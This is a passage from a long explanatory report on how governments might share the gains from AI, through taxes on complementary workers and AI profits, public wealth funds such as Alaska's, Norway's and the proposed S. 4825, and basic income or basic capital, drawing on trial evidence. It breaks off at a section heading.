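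The table applies the model's formulas to three groups of equal size and importance that each start with pay of $50,000, and assumes that only complementary workers build AI. Employers start to use AI at a productivity of 1. The last two columns give the tax on complementary workers that would keep substitutable workers' pay at $50,000 and the tax that would let both groups gain equally.

| AI productivity | Substitutable workers' pay | Complementary workers' pay | Final-goods workers' pay | Tax to prevent losses | Tax to share gains equally |
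|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | $27,500 | $82,500 | $55,000 | 27% | 33% |
| 5 | $20,300 | $101,400 | $60,800 | 29% | 40% |
| 30 | $6,500 | $193,600 | $100,000 | 22% | 48% |

As AI improves, the tax needed to prevent losses rises and then falls, because engineers' pay eventually grows much faster than the losses the tax has to cover. The tax needed to share the gains keeps rising. A government that promised only to protect people from losses could therefore eventually cut the tax, while one that promised shared prosperity would have to keep raising it.

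Retraining doesn't narrow the pay gap in this model. If some translators become engineers, engineers' pay falls, but AI also becomes cheaper to build, which lowers translators' pay. The translators who switch still gain. Pay for workers AI can replace would eventually recover if they also helped to build AI, for example by checking its output. But if AI could do that work too, the displacement would continue indefinitely.

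#### One AI company or many

All these figures assume that AI companies compete. A monopolist would charge more and produce less AI, so fewer workers would lose out, but the economy would grow less. The monopolist would also make a profit, which seems the obvious thing to tax.

Jackson and Kanik find that an AI monopolist's profit is at first too small to cover workers' losses. Suppose the monopolist's AI costs 2% less than the workers it can replace and takes over 2% of their tasks. The monopolist's profit is then at most 0.04% of those workers' old wages. If competition from AI reduces their pay by just 1%, they lose 25 times that amount. Profit depends on the margin and the number of tasks taken over, which are both small early on, while the pay cut affects everyone who does that kind of work.

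In one simulation, the monopolist's profit doesn't cover the workers' losses until AI is nearly six times as productive as when employers first used it. Before then, the government would also have to tax complementary workers. A tax on those workers alone would be enough throughout, since Jackson and Kanik show that the monopolist doesn't raise its markup enough to absorb all of AI's improvement.

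A partial tax on the profit wouldn't change the monopolist's behaviour, because the plan that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. AI would therefore still be too expensive. Capping the price at the competitive level would increase output enough to leave both groups of workers better off after taxes and transfers. Jackson and Kanik say a 100% profit tax would have the same effect, but their result depends on assuming that a company with nothing to gain would choose to produce the competitive amount. They also leave open whether the prospect of monopoly profit speeds up AI's development.

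The model's weakest point as a guide to policy is its assumption that working hours don't respond to taxes, since real engineers could work less or emigrate. It also has no separate owners of chips or data centres, so the gains go to engineers by assumption. Nvidia's accounts suggest that hardware companies have received much of them. Jackson and Kanik answer that governments should apply the tax to the owners of any scarce input into AI, including chips, energy and land. Their warning about timing fits the early evidence fairly well. OpenAI was making heavy losses in 2025, when young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI was already falling behind.

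### What AI companies have proposed, and what the law does

OpenAI made its most detailed tax proposals in a 13-page paper in April 2026. It suggested "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", higher taxes on corporate income or "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", and possible "taxes related to automated labor" (Fortune, 2026). Companies that keep and train their workers would receive incentives linked to wages, according to The Decoder (2026).

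The paper's main concern was that AI could "erode the tax base" for programmes such as Social Security (the US public pension) and Medicaid (health care for poorer people), as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026). US workers and employers together pay 15.3% of most wages towards Social Security and Medicare, the health programme for older people. Replacing one $60,000 job with software costs those two programmes $9,180 a year, unless the worker finds another job.

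A tax on sustained AI-driven returns could fall mainly on rent, while a tax on automated labour would apply whether or not the machine earned any rent. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes these ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", so none of them commits the company to much.

The investor Vinod Khosla would exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax and replace the revenue with taxes on capital. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that people who make more than $10 million a year pay 40% of all capital gains taxes. His plan would concentrate the cost on a small group whose gains rise and fall with the stock market and who can choose when to sell.

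Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that "taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax" could pay for a basic income. He would consider this if AI permanently reduced demand for labour, and he expected fast growth to provide the tax base. He gave no rates and didn't define a relevant company. A tax on AI developers alone would have a narrow base, because firms that make chips or use AI may earn more from the technology than developers do.

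Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that new taxes have often followed large economic changes, "sometimes belatedly". His examples are the modern income tax of the early twentieth century and the later spread of value added tax. Governments' early responses to automation were cautious. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in February 2017. South Korea's so-called robot tax, announced that August, only reduced an existing tax break for companies that invested in automation.

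US tax law still favours machines over workers. An employer that hires a clerk for $60,000 owes another $4,590 in payroll tax. One that spends $60,000 on servers owes no payroll tax and can deduct the whole cost in the first year. In 2025, more than 30 states also exempted qualifying data centres from sales tax on their equipment.

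## How would public ownership of shares in AI companies work?

A government can also collect part of the gains from AI by owning shares in AI companies. When the shares rise in value, the government gains along with the founders, often years before the companies have much profit to tax. It would keep the shares in a public wealth fund, which would pay out part of their value each year to individuals or to the government's budget.

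### How Norway and Alaska turn oil into income

A fund earns dividends, which companies pay in cash, and gains from rising share prices, which it can spend only by selling shares. Suppose a fund worth $100 billion receives $2 billion in dividends in a year, and its shares rise in value by $5 billion. If it pays out $5 billion, it spends all the dividends and sells $3 billion of shares. It ends the year with $102 billion, which keeps up with inflation of 2%. A fund that could never sell shares could pay out only the $2 billion in dividends.

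Norway's government saves its oil and gas revenue in a fund that held nearly 20 trillion kroner at the end of 2024, or about $300,000 for each Norwegian. The government moves money from the fund into its ordinary budget rather than paying it directly to citizens. Its guideline is to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year over time, which is the return it expects after inflation. The fund invests only outside Norway. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any one company, so it spreads its risk widely and doesn't run the companies it invests in.

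Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from its Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976 to save part of the state's oil royalties. For decades a formula gave residents roughly half of the fund's average earnings. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the constitution, which protects the fund's principal, doesn't protect the dividend. The legislature has set the amount in budget negotiations since then, as Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) explains.

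The payments have varied widely as a result. Each resident received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 of energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The Juneau Independent (2026) reports that the 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

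The fund could afford far more than $1,000. It was worth $83 billion in 2025, and state law lets the legislature spend about 5% of its average value each year, or roughly $6,000 for each recipient. But the fund also pays for 50% to 60% of the state's operations, so Alaskans are arguing about whether to take the money as cash or spend it on schools and health care. A $1,000 dividend costs $685 million, nearly half as much as the state education department. Cathy Giessel, the Republican majority leader in the state senate, told Fortune (2023) that some families had come to rely on the dividend but would need it less if the state had better jobs and a pension for public employees.

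### S. 4825: half of every large AI company

The most ambitious plan to apply this model to AI is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It has little chance of passing while Republicans control Congress, but it is the only current American proposal with a full legal text, so it shows what large-scale public ownership would involve.

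The bill covers any company whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. Those businesses include large data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The tax would therefore apply to Nvidia as well as OpenAI, which matters because chipmakers have earned far more from AI than developers have. It would not apply to power companies or firms that only use AI.

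Each company would pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to leave the government holding 50%. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government, as *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, explains. A founder who owned 20 of the original shares would keep them, but their stake would fall from 20% to 10%. The government would receive the same fraction of every class of share, so founders couldn't stay in charge by keeping the shares with extra votes to themselves. A company that handed over too few shares would owe enough to bring the government's holding up to 60%. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the government.

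Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI business. The new AI company couldn't share directors or joint ventures with a business outside AI, and no such business could own it. Alphabet would have to part with Google's AI models and data centres, and Microsoft apparently couldn't keep its 27% of OpenAI. The deadline looks unrealistic. AT&T needed two years to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to in January 1982.

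A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The president would choose the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could come from one party. They would serve for five years, could own no AI shares, and couldn't work for an AI company for five years after leaving. The commission would vote the fund's shares, publish those votes every quarter, and put as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors could prioritize worker welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment over profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority but couldn't pass one by itself.

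### Where the $1,000 would come from

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could initially pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct. The bill sets the annual payout at 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs, and 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 for each of about 342 million Americans.

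The bill only authorises Congress to spend the 5%, so Congress would have to pass a law each year to release the money, and it could choose to fund health care, education or housing instead of sending cheques. Alaska's legislature makes this choice every year.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so dividends are the obvious source. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 paid about $630 billion in 2024. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders said the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms don't make a profit.

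Even the profitable companies pay very little in dividends. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia paid out about 1% of its profit, or $834 million. Half of that would have been about $1.20 for each American. Nvidia spent roughly $34 billion, about 40 times what it paid in dividends, buying back its own shares. Buybacks give cash only to shareholders who sell, so a fund that kept all its shares would have received none of that money.

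Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who developed the idea behind the bill, suggest in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund could also regularly sell some shares, borrow against them, or earn money from financial contracts based on them. The bill may allow this, because it bars payouts that *require* a sale but doesn't clearly forbid the commission from selling for other reasons. However, Roll Call read it as a ban on selling, and a court might too.

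If the fund did sell shares, the public would gradually lose control. Selling 5% of its shares each year would reduce a 50% stake to 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, warns that sales might eventually leave no revenue. That seems too pessimistic, because the remaining shares would keep their total value if their price rose by about 5.3% a year. But a fund that receives almost no dividends can't pay out 5% a year and also keep half the votes, so Congress would have to choose between smaller payouts, higher dividends and fewer votes.

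### OpenAI's offer of a much smaller stake

OpenAI called for a public wealth fund in its April policy paper, and in July the Financial Times reported that the company was in early talks about giving the US government 5% of its shares. Under the plan, each of the other leading American developers would also put 5% of its shares into the fund, which would invest and pay dividends much as Alaska's does. Companies would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing for them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% and says the talks had gone on for more than a year.

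NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) puts the value of a 5% stake at $42.6 billion, based on a March funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Paying out 5% of the stake's value each year would come to $2.1 billion, or only about $6 per American. The table applies the same payout rate to other stakes. It values all the AI businesses that S. 4825 covers at $14 trillion, since a half stake in them would be worth $7 trillion.

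| Stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payout per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of OpenAI | $8.5 billion | $1.20 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 |
| 5% of all the AI businesses that S. 4825 covers | $700 billion | $102 |
| 50% of the same businesses | $7 trillion | $1,023 |

A 5% stake could become important if AI companies came to earn a large part of the world's income. If their value rose twentyfold, the payment in the third row would rise to about $2,050 a year at today's prices. Until then, the payments would be too small to replace anyone's wages. The possibility of such growth is probably the best argument for starting small, because a government that already owns 5% wouldn't have to overcome opposition from the world's richest companies to get it later.

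Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that companies would want lighter regulation in return for voluntarily giving the government shares. They also expect that the deal would be negotiated in private and that the shares would carry no votes. They point out that a later administration could undo such a contract without asking the public. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that developers may want the state as a shareholder because it would protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their own failure to make money. S. 4825 forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company, and a donated stake would need a similar rule.

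### What the Trump administration has done

On 5 June, President Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss giving the public a stake in them. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Any deal as large as OpenAI's would probably need an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service reported in late August that no details had come out as of July.

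The administration has bought shares in other industries without waiting for such an act. It took 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money Congress had provided for grants, and has since announced stakes in more than two dozen companies. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that the Intel stake is now worth five times what the government paid. That is a gain of about $36 billion, or just over $100 per American if the government sold at that price and divided the gain equally. One profitable purchase is weak evidence that governments choose shares well, and no one receives any of the gain while the government holds the stake.

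Canada has bought a stake in the AI developer Cohere. According to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026), the government announced an investment of up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in October, mainly to make Canada less dependent on American and Chinese companies. Taxpayers could lose that money if Cohere fails, whereas a government that received shares as a gift or a tax would lose only the gains it had hoped for.

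### South Korea's dividend without shares

South Korea has come closer than the United States to paying a dividend from AI, though its proposal wouldn't involve public ownership of the companies. In May 2026, after the value of the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix had risen sharply, the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, proposed a "citizen dividend" from the AI industry's excess profits. Share prices in Seoul fell by as much as 5%, and officials quickly said he didn't mean a windfall tax, according to headlines collected in *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, a Chinese news report by 鲍.

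In August the government announced a Future Fund to save unexpected tax revenue from the chip boom (Jun, 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). Officials would set a benchmark based on the average growth of tax revenue over the past ten years and put any revenue above it into the fund. If the benchmark for a year were 400 trillion won and the government expected to collect 430 trillion, it would save 30 trillion. When revenue fell below the benchmark, the fund would pay money back into the budget.

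Under the old rules, about 40% of domestic tax revenue went automatically to local schools and local governments, so they would have received about 12 trillion of that 30 trillion won. The government now wants to fill the fund first, and local education chiefs are fighting the change. The planned uses are support for young people, regional development, education and new industries such as AI, with no cash for households. *Korea to launch $13.9 bil. sovereign wealth fund for strategic industries* (Lee, 2026) describes another new fund, of 20 trillion won, which will invest in Korean companies in strategic industries, including AI and chips, but its purpose is also industrial growth.

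The idea of a dividend returned in December as the "K-Bonus". Household incomes had fallen by 2.1% after inflation in the third quarter despite the chip boom, and the leader of the ruling Democratic Party proposed giving the extra tax revenue to the public. Some analysts suggested using a fifth of the Future Fund's planned spending for 2027, which would pay everyone about 150,000 won, or $114. But the fiscal researcher Rhie Sang-min told the Korea Times that the rule letting the government adjust a fifth of the spending applies only to existing programmes (Kim, 2026, *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*). A bonus would need a supplementary budget and parliament's approval. The opposition calls the bonus vote-buying and warns that it would push up prices while the central bank is raising interest rates.

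The Korean approach has one clear advantage over S. 4825, which is that a profitable company must pay its tax in cash whether or not it wants to pay a dividend, so the Korean government already has money it could share. However, the approach raises nothing from companies that are rising in value but not yet making a profit. The government also faces much the same risk as a shareholder, because two companies account for most of the growth in tax revenue.

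### A regulator with money at stake

A government that owns AI shares loses money when it restrains AI companies. If a safety rule reduced the value of the companies covered by S. 4825 by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and the yearly payout would fall by about $100 a person. Voters who relied on the payment might then oppose even a sensible rule. Two former officials who ran the US chip subsidy programme raised this problem in the case of Intel, asking whether policymakers would act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders".

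Companies could exploit the conflict. The American Action Forum expects them to use the government's seats on their boards to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, or to help them win government contracts. Avi-Yonah adds that voters may blame the government if a company it partly owns causes serious harm. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, fears that merging state and company would make mass surveillance easier.

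Defenders of the bill answer that its commission is independent of the White House, publishes its votes and has public safety among its goals. The conflict also isn't entirely new, since the corporate tax already makes the government a partner in companies' profits and losses, as the economist Dean Baker has argued. That is fair, but citizens don't get a yearly cheque that visibly depends on how much tax Nvidia pays. The commission's independence is also less secure than it looks. A party that held the White House and both chambers would choose everyone on the lists as well as the final members. It could still win votes despite having to leave at least three seats to people outside the party, because a majority takes only four.

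One solution is to separate control from income. A golden share gives a government special rights, such as a veto over a takeover or a new factory abroad, without a large financial interest. The US government holds one in U.S. Steel, and Britain has used them in privatised utilities. Avi-Yonah would prefer a golden share for AI because he thinks the main reason to own part of these companies is to regulate them. Non-voting shares would bring in money without control. A country that wanted both control and income could give the golden share to a safety regulator and the non-voting shares to a separate fund. Neither institution would then have to weigh safety against its own returns, although politicians would still be responsible for both.

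### Would the courts allow it?

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation. Before the text of Sanders's bill came out, the law professor Ilya Somin argued in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that seizing half of a company's shares is plainly a taking, even if it is called a tax. Otherwise, he argued, the government could take over a house by demanding a tax payable in rights to use the land. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small piece of roof for a cable box.

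Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that governments may collect taxes in things other than cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax from oyster packers in shells, which the state used to rebuild the oyster beds. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that shares are ordinary articles of commerce, just as shells were. The precedent supports their case on the form of payment but has little bearing on the size of this tax or on control, because Maryland took a tenth of the shells and got no say in how the packers ran their businesses. Opponents could also argue that this is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might sue. The government could avoid most of these problems by collecting ordinary cash taxes and using the money to buy shares for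 a fund.

Somin also attacks the bill's moral basis, the claim that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. He argues that every book and refrigerator also draws on earlier people's knowledge, so the same reasoning would justify taking almost anything. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think AI is different because the models would be worthless without the public's data, which companies often used without consent. Somin answers that people whose work a company used illegally should sue for damages, since a national fund would pay a novelist the same amount as someone who had never written a word. He is right about compensation for individuals, but this isn't an argument against a fund meant to give everyone an income if wages fall.

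### New investment under a 50% owner

The one-time tax in S. 4825 comes too late to discourage past investments, but the rule that a company must give the government a free share for every share it later issues to others could discourage new ones. Suppose a company is worth $200 million and the fund owns half. The company raises $20 million from new investors to build a data centre that is worth exactly what it cost, so the company is then worth $220 million. The fund still owns half, now worth $110 million, and the new investors have their $20 million. That leaves $90 million for the original private shareholders, who had $100 million before.

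Those shareholders would break even only if the data centre were worth $40 million, twice its cost. They would therefore turn down many projects that would benefit the economy. Borrowing the money or using past profits would avoid the problem, because the fund would then bear half the cost. But young AI companies have little profit to reinvest and rely heavily on shares to raise money and pay staff. The bill could fix much of the problem by letting the government's stake shrink when a company raises new money, as any other shareholder's does.

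The $200 million threshold also creates a sudden jump in what a company owes, which the windfall clause's brackets avoid. If a start-up worth $4 billion increased its revenue from $199 million to $201 million, its owners would lose $2 billion. To avoid this, it might turn customers away or sell itself to a larger rival. Raising the stake gradually, perhaps starting at 1% when revenue reaches $200 million, would make the jump smaller.

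### One owner for every rival

A fund that owns half of every large AI company gains if they stop competing. If the rival developers in the translation example all charged $99 a contract instead of $10, whichever one got the contract would make a profit of $89, and the fund would own half of that. The American Action Forum points out that US antitrust law bars the same person from serving as a director of two competitors. It doubts that the bill's ban on coordinating rivals would work when all the fund's directors have the same goals.

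The think tank goes too far in calling common ownership generally illegal, since the biggest managers of index funds hold shares in most competing American companies. Those managers, however, usually own less than a tenth of each company and don't appoint half its board. The commission would at least have fair competition as a goal, and members of the public who pay for AI would be hurt by high prices. But about half of the extra money that higher prices took from users worldwide would go to the fund, and Congress would face pressure to keep the payments up.

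### Owning a little of everything

A fund could instead hold a small part of every company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention a levy of 2% of the shares of all companies listed on US exchanges, which they say would raise $1 trillion. At 5% a year, that would pay each person about $146 annually. A larger levy could raise the same $7 trillion as S. 4825. If all those companies and the big private AI developers were together worth $70 trillion, including the $14 trillion of AI businesses that the bill covers, the government could take 10% of all of them instead of 50% of the AI businesses. The table shows what each fund would pay per person at 5% a year.

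| What happens | 50% of AI businesses | 10% of all companies |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1,020 | $1,020 |
| AI businesses triple in value, others don't change | $3,070 | $1,430 |
| AI businesses lose half their value, others don't change | $510 | $920 |
| AI businesses lose half their value, others gain 50% | $510 | $1,330 |

The second row is the best argument for a fund that holds only AI shares. Such a fund would pay most if AI companies took the largest part of the income, which may be when workers most need the money. The last row shows what would happen if competition made AI cheap and the firms that use it kept the savings. An AI-only fund would then halve the public's payments just as AI was making the rest of the economy richer. Since nobody knows which companies will get the gains, the broader fund seems safer, and a government particularly worried about the outcome in the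 second row could hold some extra AI shares.

A broad fund would also reduce the other problems. If AI businesses made up a fifth of the fund, a safety rule that cut their value by 10% would cut the fund's value by 2%, so the government would have less reason to protect them. With 10% of the votes in each company, the fund couldn't run any of them or dominate every rival's board. It would need a much wider tax, though, and listed companies such as bakeries and railways would object to paying for AI's effect on jobs. Korea's method of saving tax revenue or Norway's method of buying shares on the open market would avoid that objection, but building a large fund would take longer.

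A broad fund would also need permission to sell shares. Large American companies pay annual dividends of a little over 1% of their value, which on $7 trillion would be about $250 a person. At Norway's 3% rate, the payment would be about $610. The fund could pay the 5% in Sanders's bill over the long run only if returns stayed high, and Congress could spend more than that in an election year.

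## Should people receive cash, capital, computing power or protected jobs?

A government that has collected part of the gains from AI still has to decide what to hand out. Suppose the United States had $342 billion a year to share, which is close to what the fund in Sanders's bill would pay. It could give each of its 342 million residents $1,000 in cash, shares or computing power. It could also spend the whole sum on people who had lost work to AI, which would come to $68,400 each if there were five million of them.

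These options cost the same, but they help different people at different times, and only some of them grow with the economy.

### Cash: what people did with $1,000 a month

Researchers have tested basic income more than the alternatives, although mostly with temporary payments to small groups. No country has adopted a permanent basic income.

The most thorough American trial came from OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois whose household incomes were at most three times the poverty line. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50. Household income had averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by 40%.

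Recipients' employment rate was 4.1 percentage points lower than the comparison group's, and they worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut back by about as much. For every dollar of transfer, the household earned 28 cents less. On the extra $11,400 a year, that came to about $3,200, leaving the household roughly $8,200 better off. People used the free time mostly for leisure.

The AI Pledge for Humanity argues that a basic income would give workers "the power to say no" to bad jobs. The trial by Vivalt and colleagues found little sign of this. They saw no improvement across 35 measures of job quality and could rule out a rise in hourly pay of more than 58 cents. They also found no clear increase in new businesses or degrees. Recipients were happier in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

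The government lost only about 4 cents of tax revenue per dollar paid out. Vivalt and colleagues also point out that recipients chose the time off, so it was presumably worth more to them than the wages they gave up.

A German trial found no measurable effect on employment, but it was too small to rule out a fall as large as the American one. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who did not. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and were not unemployed at the start. The margin of error for the employment effect was 5 percentage points either way. Working hours fell by about 1.3 a week, much as in the United States. Government revenue fell by roughly €90 a month per recipient, or 7.5% of the payment, though the true fall could be zero.

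The two trials' results differ more on well-being. The Germans' mental health and life satisfaction improved considerably, and much of the gain lasted after the payments stopped, according to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a review by two economists who worked on European trials. They suggest that generous, predictable payments let people make real changes to their lives. But the American payments were also fairly generous and equally predictable, so differences between the participants or the countries may matter more.

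Most other American pilots provide weaker evidence than OpenResearch's study. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) reviewed them and reported a fall in employment of 3.2 percentage points, but advised caution because most pilots were small and lost many participants. The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show* reports an average dropout rate of 37% among the 26 pilots with usable figures. In OpenResearch's study, 96% of participants answered the final main survey.

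#### A permanent payment in Alaska

Alaska's dividend is the best evidence on a payment that people expect to continue, because nearly every resident has received one each year since 1982. This leaves no comparison group within the state, so Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that resembled it before the dividend began. Employment was no lower in Alaska. The share of people working part time was 1.8 percentage points higher, possibly because full-time workers cut their hours or because people without jobs took part-time ones.

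Evidence from lottery winners implies that Alaska's dividend should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think local spending offset this, because Alaskans spent their dividends in shops and restaurants, which then hired more people. They calculated from other research that this spending should add about 1 point to employment. Together, the two effects would reduce employment by about 0.7 points, which is slightly worse than their main estimate.

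A national basic income might not have the same benefit. Alaska's fund earns its money from investments around the world, so the dividend brings new spending power into the state. A country that taxed its own residents to pay for a basic income would mostly move spending power between them. The dividend also came to only about $3,900 a year for an average family, which is too little to live on, so the study is weak evidence of how many people would stop working if they could afford to.

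### What a three-year trial can't show

Short trials of cash payments probably understate how much a permanent payment would reduce work. Someone who receives $1,000 a month for three years gets $36,000 and will need a job when the money stops, while a 30-year-old who expected the same payment until the age of 80 would be counting on $600,000 and could retire early. Short trials may also understate the benefits of a permanent payment, since people are more likely to start a long training course or a business if they know the money will continue.

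*Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* describes an experiment in Kenya that promised some villages $22.50 a month per person for 12 years, gave others the same monthly amount for two years, and gave others a single payment of $500. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared the results after two years. People in the villages with the 12-year promise did not work less overall, but many moved from wage jobs into self-employment, and local businesses grew. The two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects, even though both groups had received the same amount by then. The lump sums worked at least as well as the 12-year promise, probably because they let people buy something large at once. These villages were very poor, so the size of the effects won't carry over to rich countries, but the finding that people respond to how long they expect payments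 to last may well apply there too.

Trials also leave out the taxes needed to fund the payments. *Guaranteed Income Pilots* (Landry, 2024) argues that a permanent, universal programme requires financing decisions that a pilot can ignore. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculated that giving everyone in Britain £1,000 a month would cost £835 billion a year, almost four times the budget of the National Health Service. In the United States, $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or 14% of GDP.

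Many people would pay their own grant back in tax, so the cost to them would be much less than these totals suggest. With a flat 14% tax on all income, someone with $30,000 would pay $4,200 and receive $12,000, while someone with $200,000 would pay $28,000 and receive the same $12,000. But both would keep 14 cents less of each extra dollar they earned, and no trial has tested how people would respond.

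Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income*, modelled the whole economy over several generations. They found large losses in welfare however the government financed the payments, mainly because of changes in saving and in how much parents invested in their children's skills. This is a serious objection to a basic income in an economy that depends on human skills, but a weaker one if AI makes most of those skills unnecessary. *On the UBI Paper*, a commentary on the OpenResearch trial, makes a similar point about the trials, which provide little evidence about a world in which many people can't find useful work. If their work was no longer worth paying for, it would hardly matter that they did less of it. Being able to refuse or leave a job would also give them less bargaining power, because an employer with a cheaper machine wouldn't mind if they quit.

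### Capital: accounts instead of cheques

Universal basic capital gives people assets that earn an income. One version is a public fund that issues everyone an equal, permanent claim on its returns. Another is an account in each person's name.

The United States already has such accounts for children, called Trump accounts, which were created by a law passed in July 2025. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each child born a citizen from 2025 to 2028, families can add up to $5,000 a year, and the money stays in US stock index funds until the child turns 18. If shares return 5% a year after inflation, the $1,000 alone would grow to about $2,400 by then, while a child whose parents add the maximum every year would have about $143,000. The accounts could therefore widen gaps between families unless the government deposits much more for poorer children.

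Anthropic proposes making the accounts permanent and extending them to young people starting work, then to workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Owners could withdraw money for retraining or moving house. Anthropic also wants the accounts to hold shares in AI companies. They currently "can hold only index funds", according to its summary of the plan.

The index funds already invest heavily in AI companies. A child with $1,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 has more than $400 in eight companies with large AI businesses, including Nvidia. But the child has no stake in private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If the accounts bought shares in those developers at the market price, the existing owners would receive full value for them. Wealth would move from owners to the public only if the shares were donated or paid for by a tax.

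#### Slow to start, but able to grow

Capital is a poor way to help someone who loses a job next year. If the government gives a person $1,000 of shares every year and the person spends only the 5% return, they have $50 to spend in the first year. They don't reach $1,000 a year until the account holds $20,000, after 20 years of deposits. Giving the person the same amount in cash would provide $1,000 a year from the start. Anthropic accepts that its accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term and argues that this is why they should begin early.

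Capital does better once AI makes the economy grow quickly. Suppose that, after inflation, total income grows by 8% a year, capital income grows by 10%, and shares return 15%. A person who owns $20,000 of shares spends 5% of their value each year, starting with $1,000, and reinvests the rest of the return. The table compares this income with three kinds of cash payment that also start at $1,000.

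| Form | First year | After 20 years | After 20 years, if share prices then halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash that rises only with prices | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cash tied to average income | $1,000 | $4,660 | $4,660 |
| Cash tied to capital income | $1,000 | $6,730 | $6,730, if profits hold up |
| Shares | $1,000 | $6,730 | $3,360 |

The first payment keeps its buying power, but its recipients fall far behind everyone else because average income more than quadruples. The shares keep pace with capital income because they are part of the capital, but only if the owner reinvests enough of the return. Someone who spent the whole 15% return would receive $3,000 in the first year and the same amount after 20 years, while the country's stock of machines would have grown almost sevenfold.

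In theory, a law that tied cash payments to capital income would work just as well as giving people shares, and it would protect them from a fall in share prices. Growiec and colleagues still prefer shares, partly because what people receive would grow automatically, whereas taxpayers who own the capital would have strong reason to oppose increases in a cash payment. Alaska's legislature has already let a payment fall below what a formula promised.

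#### When people sell

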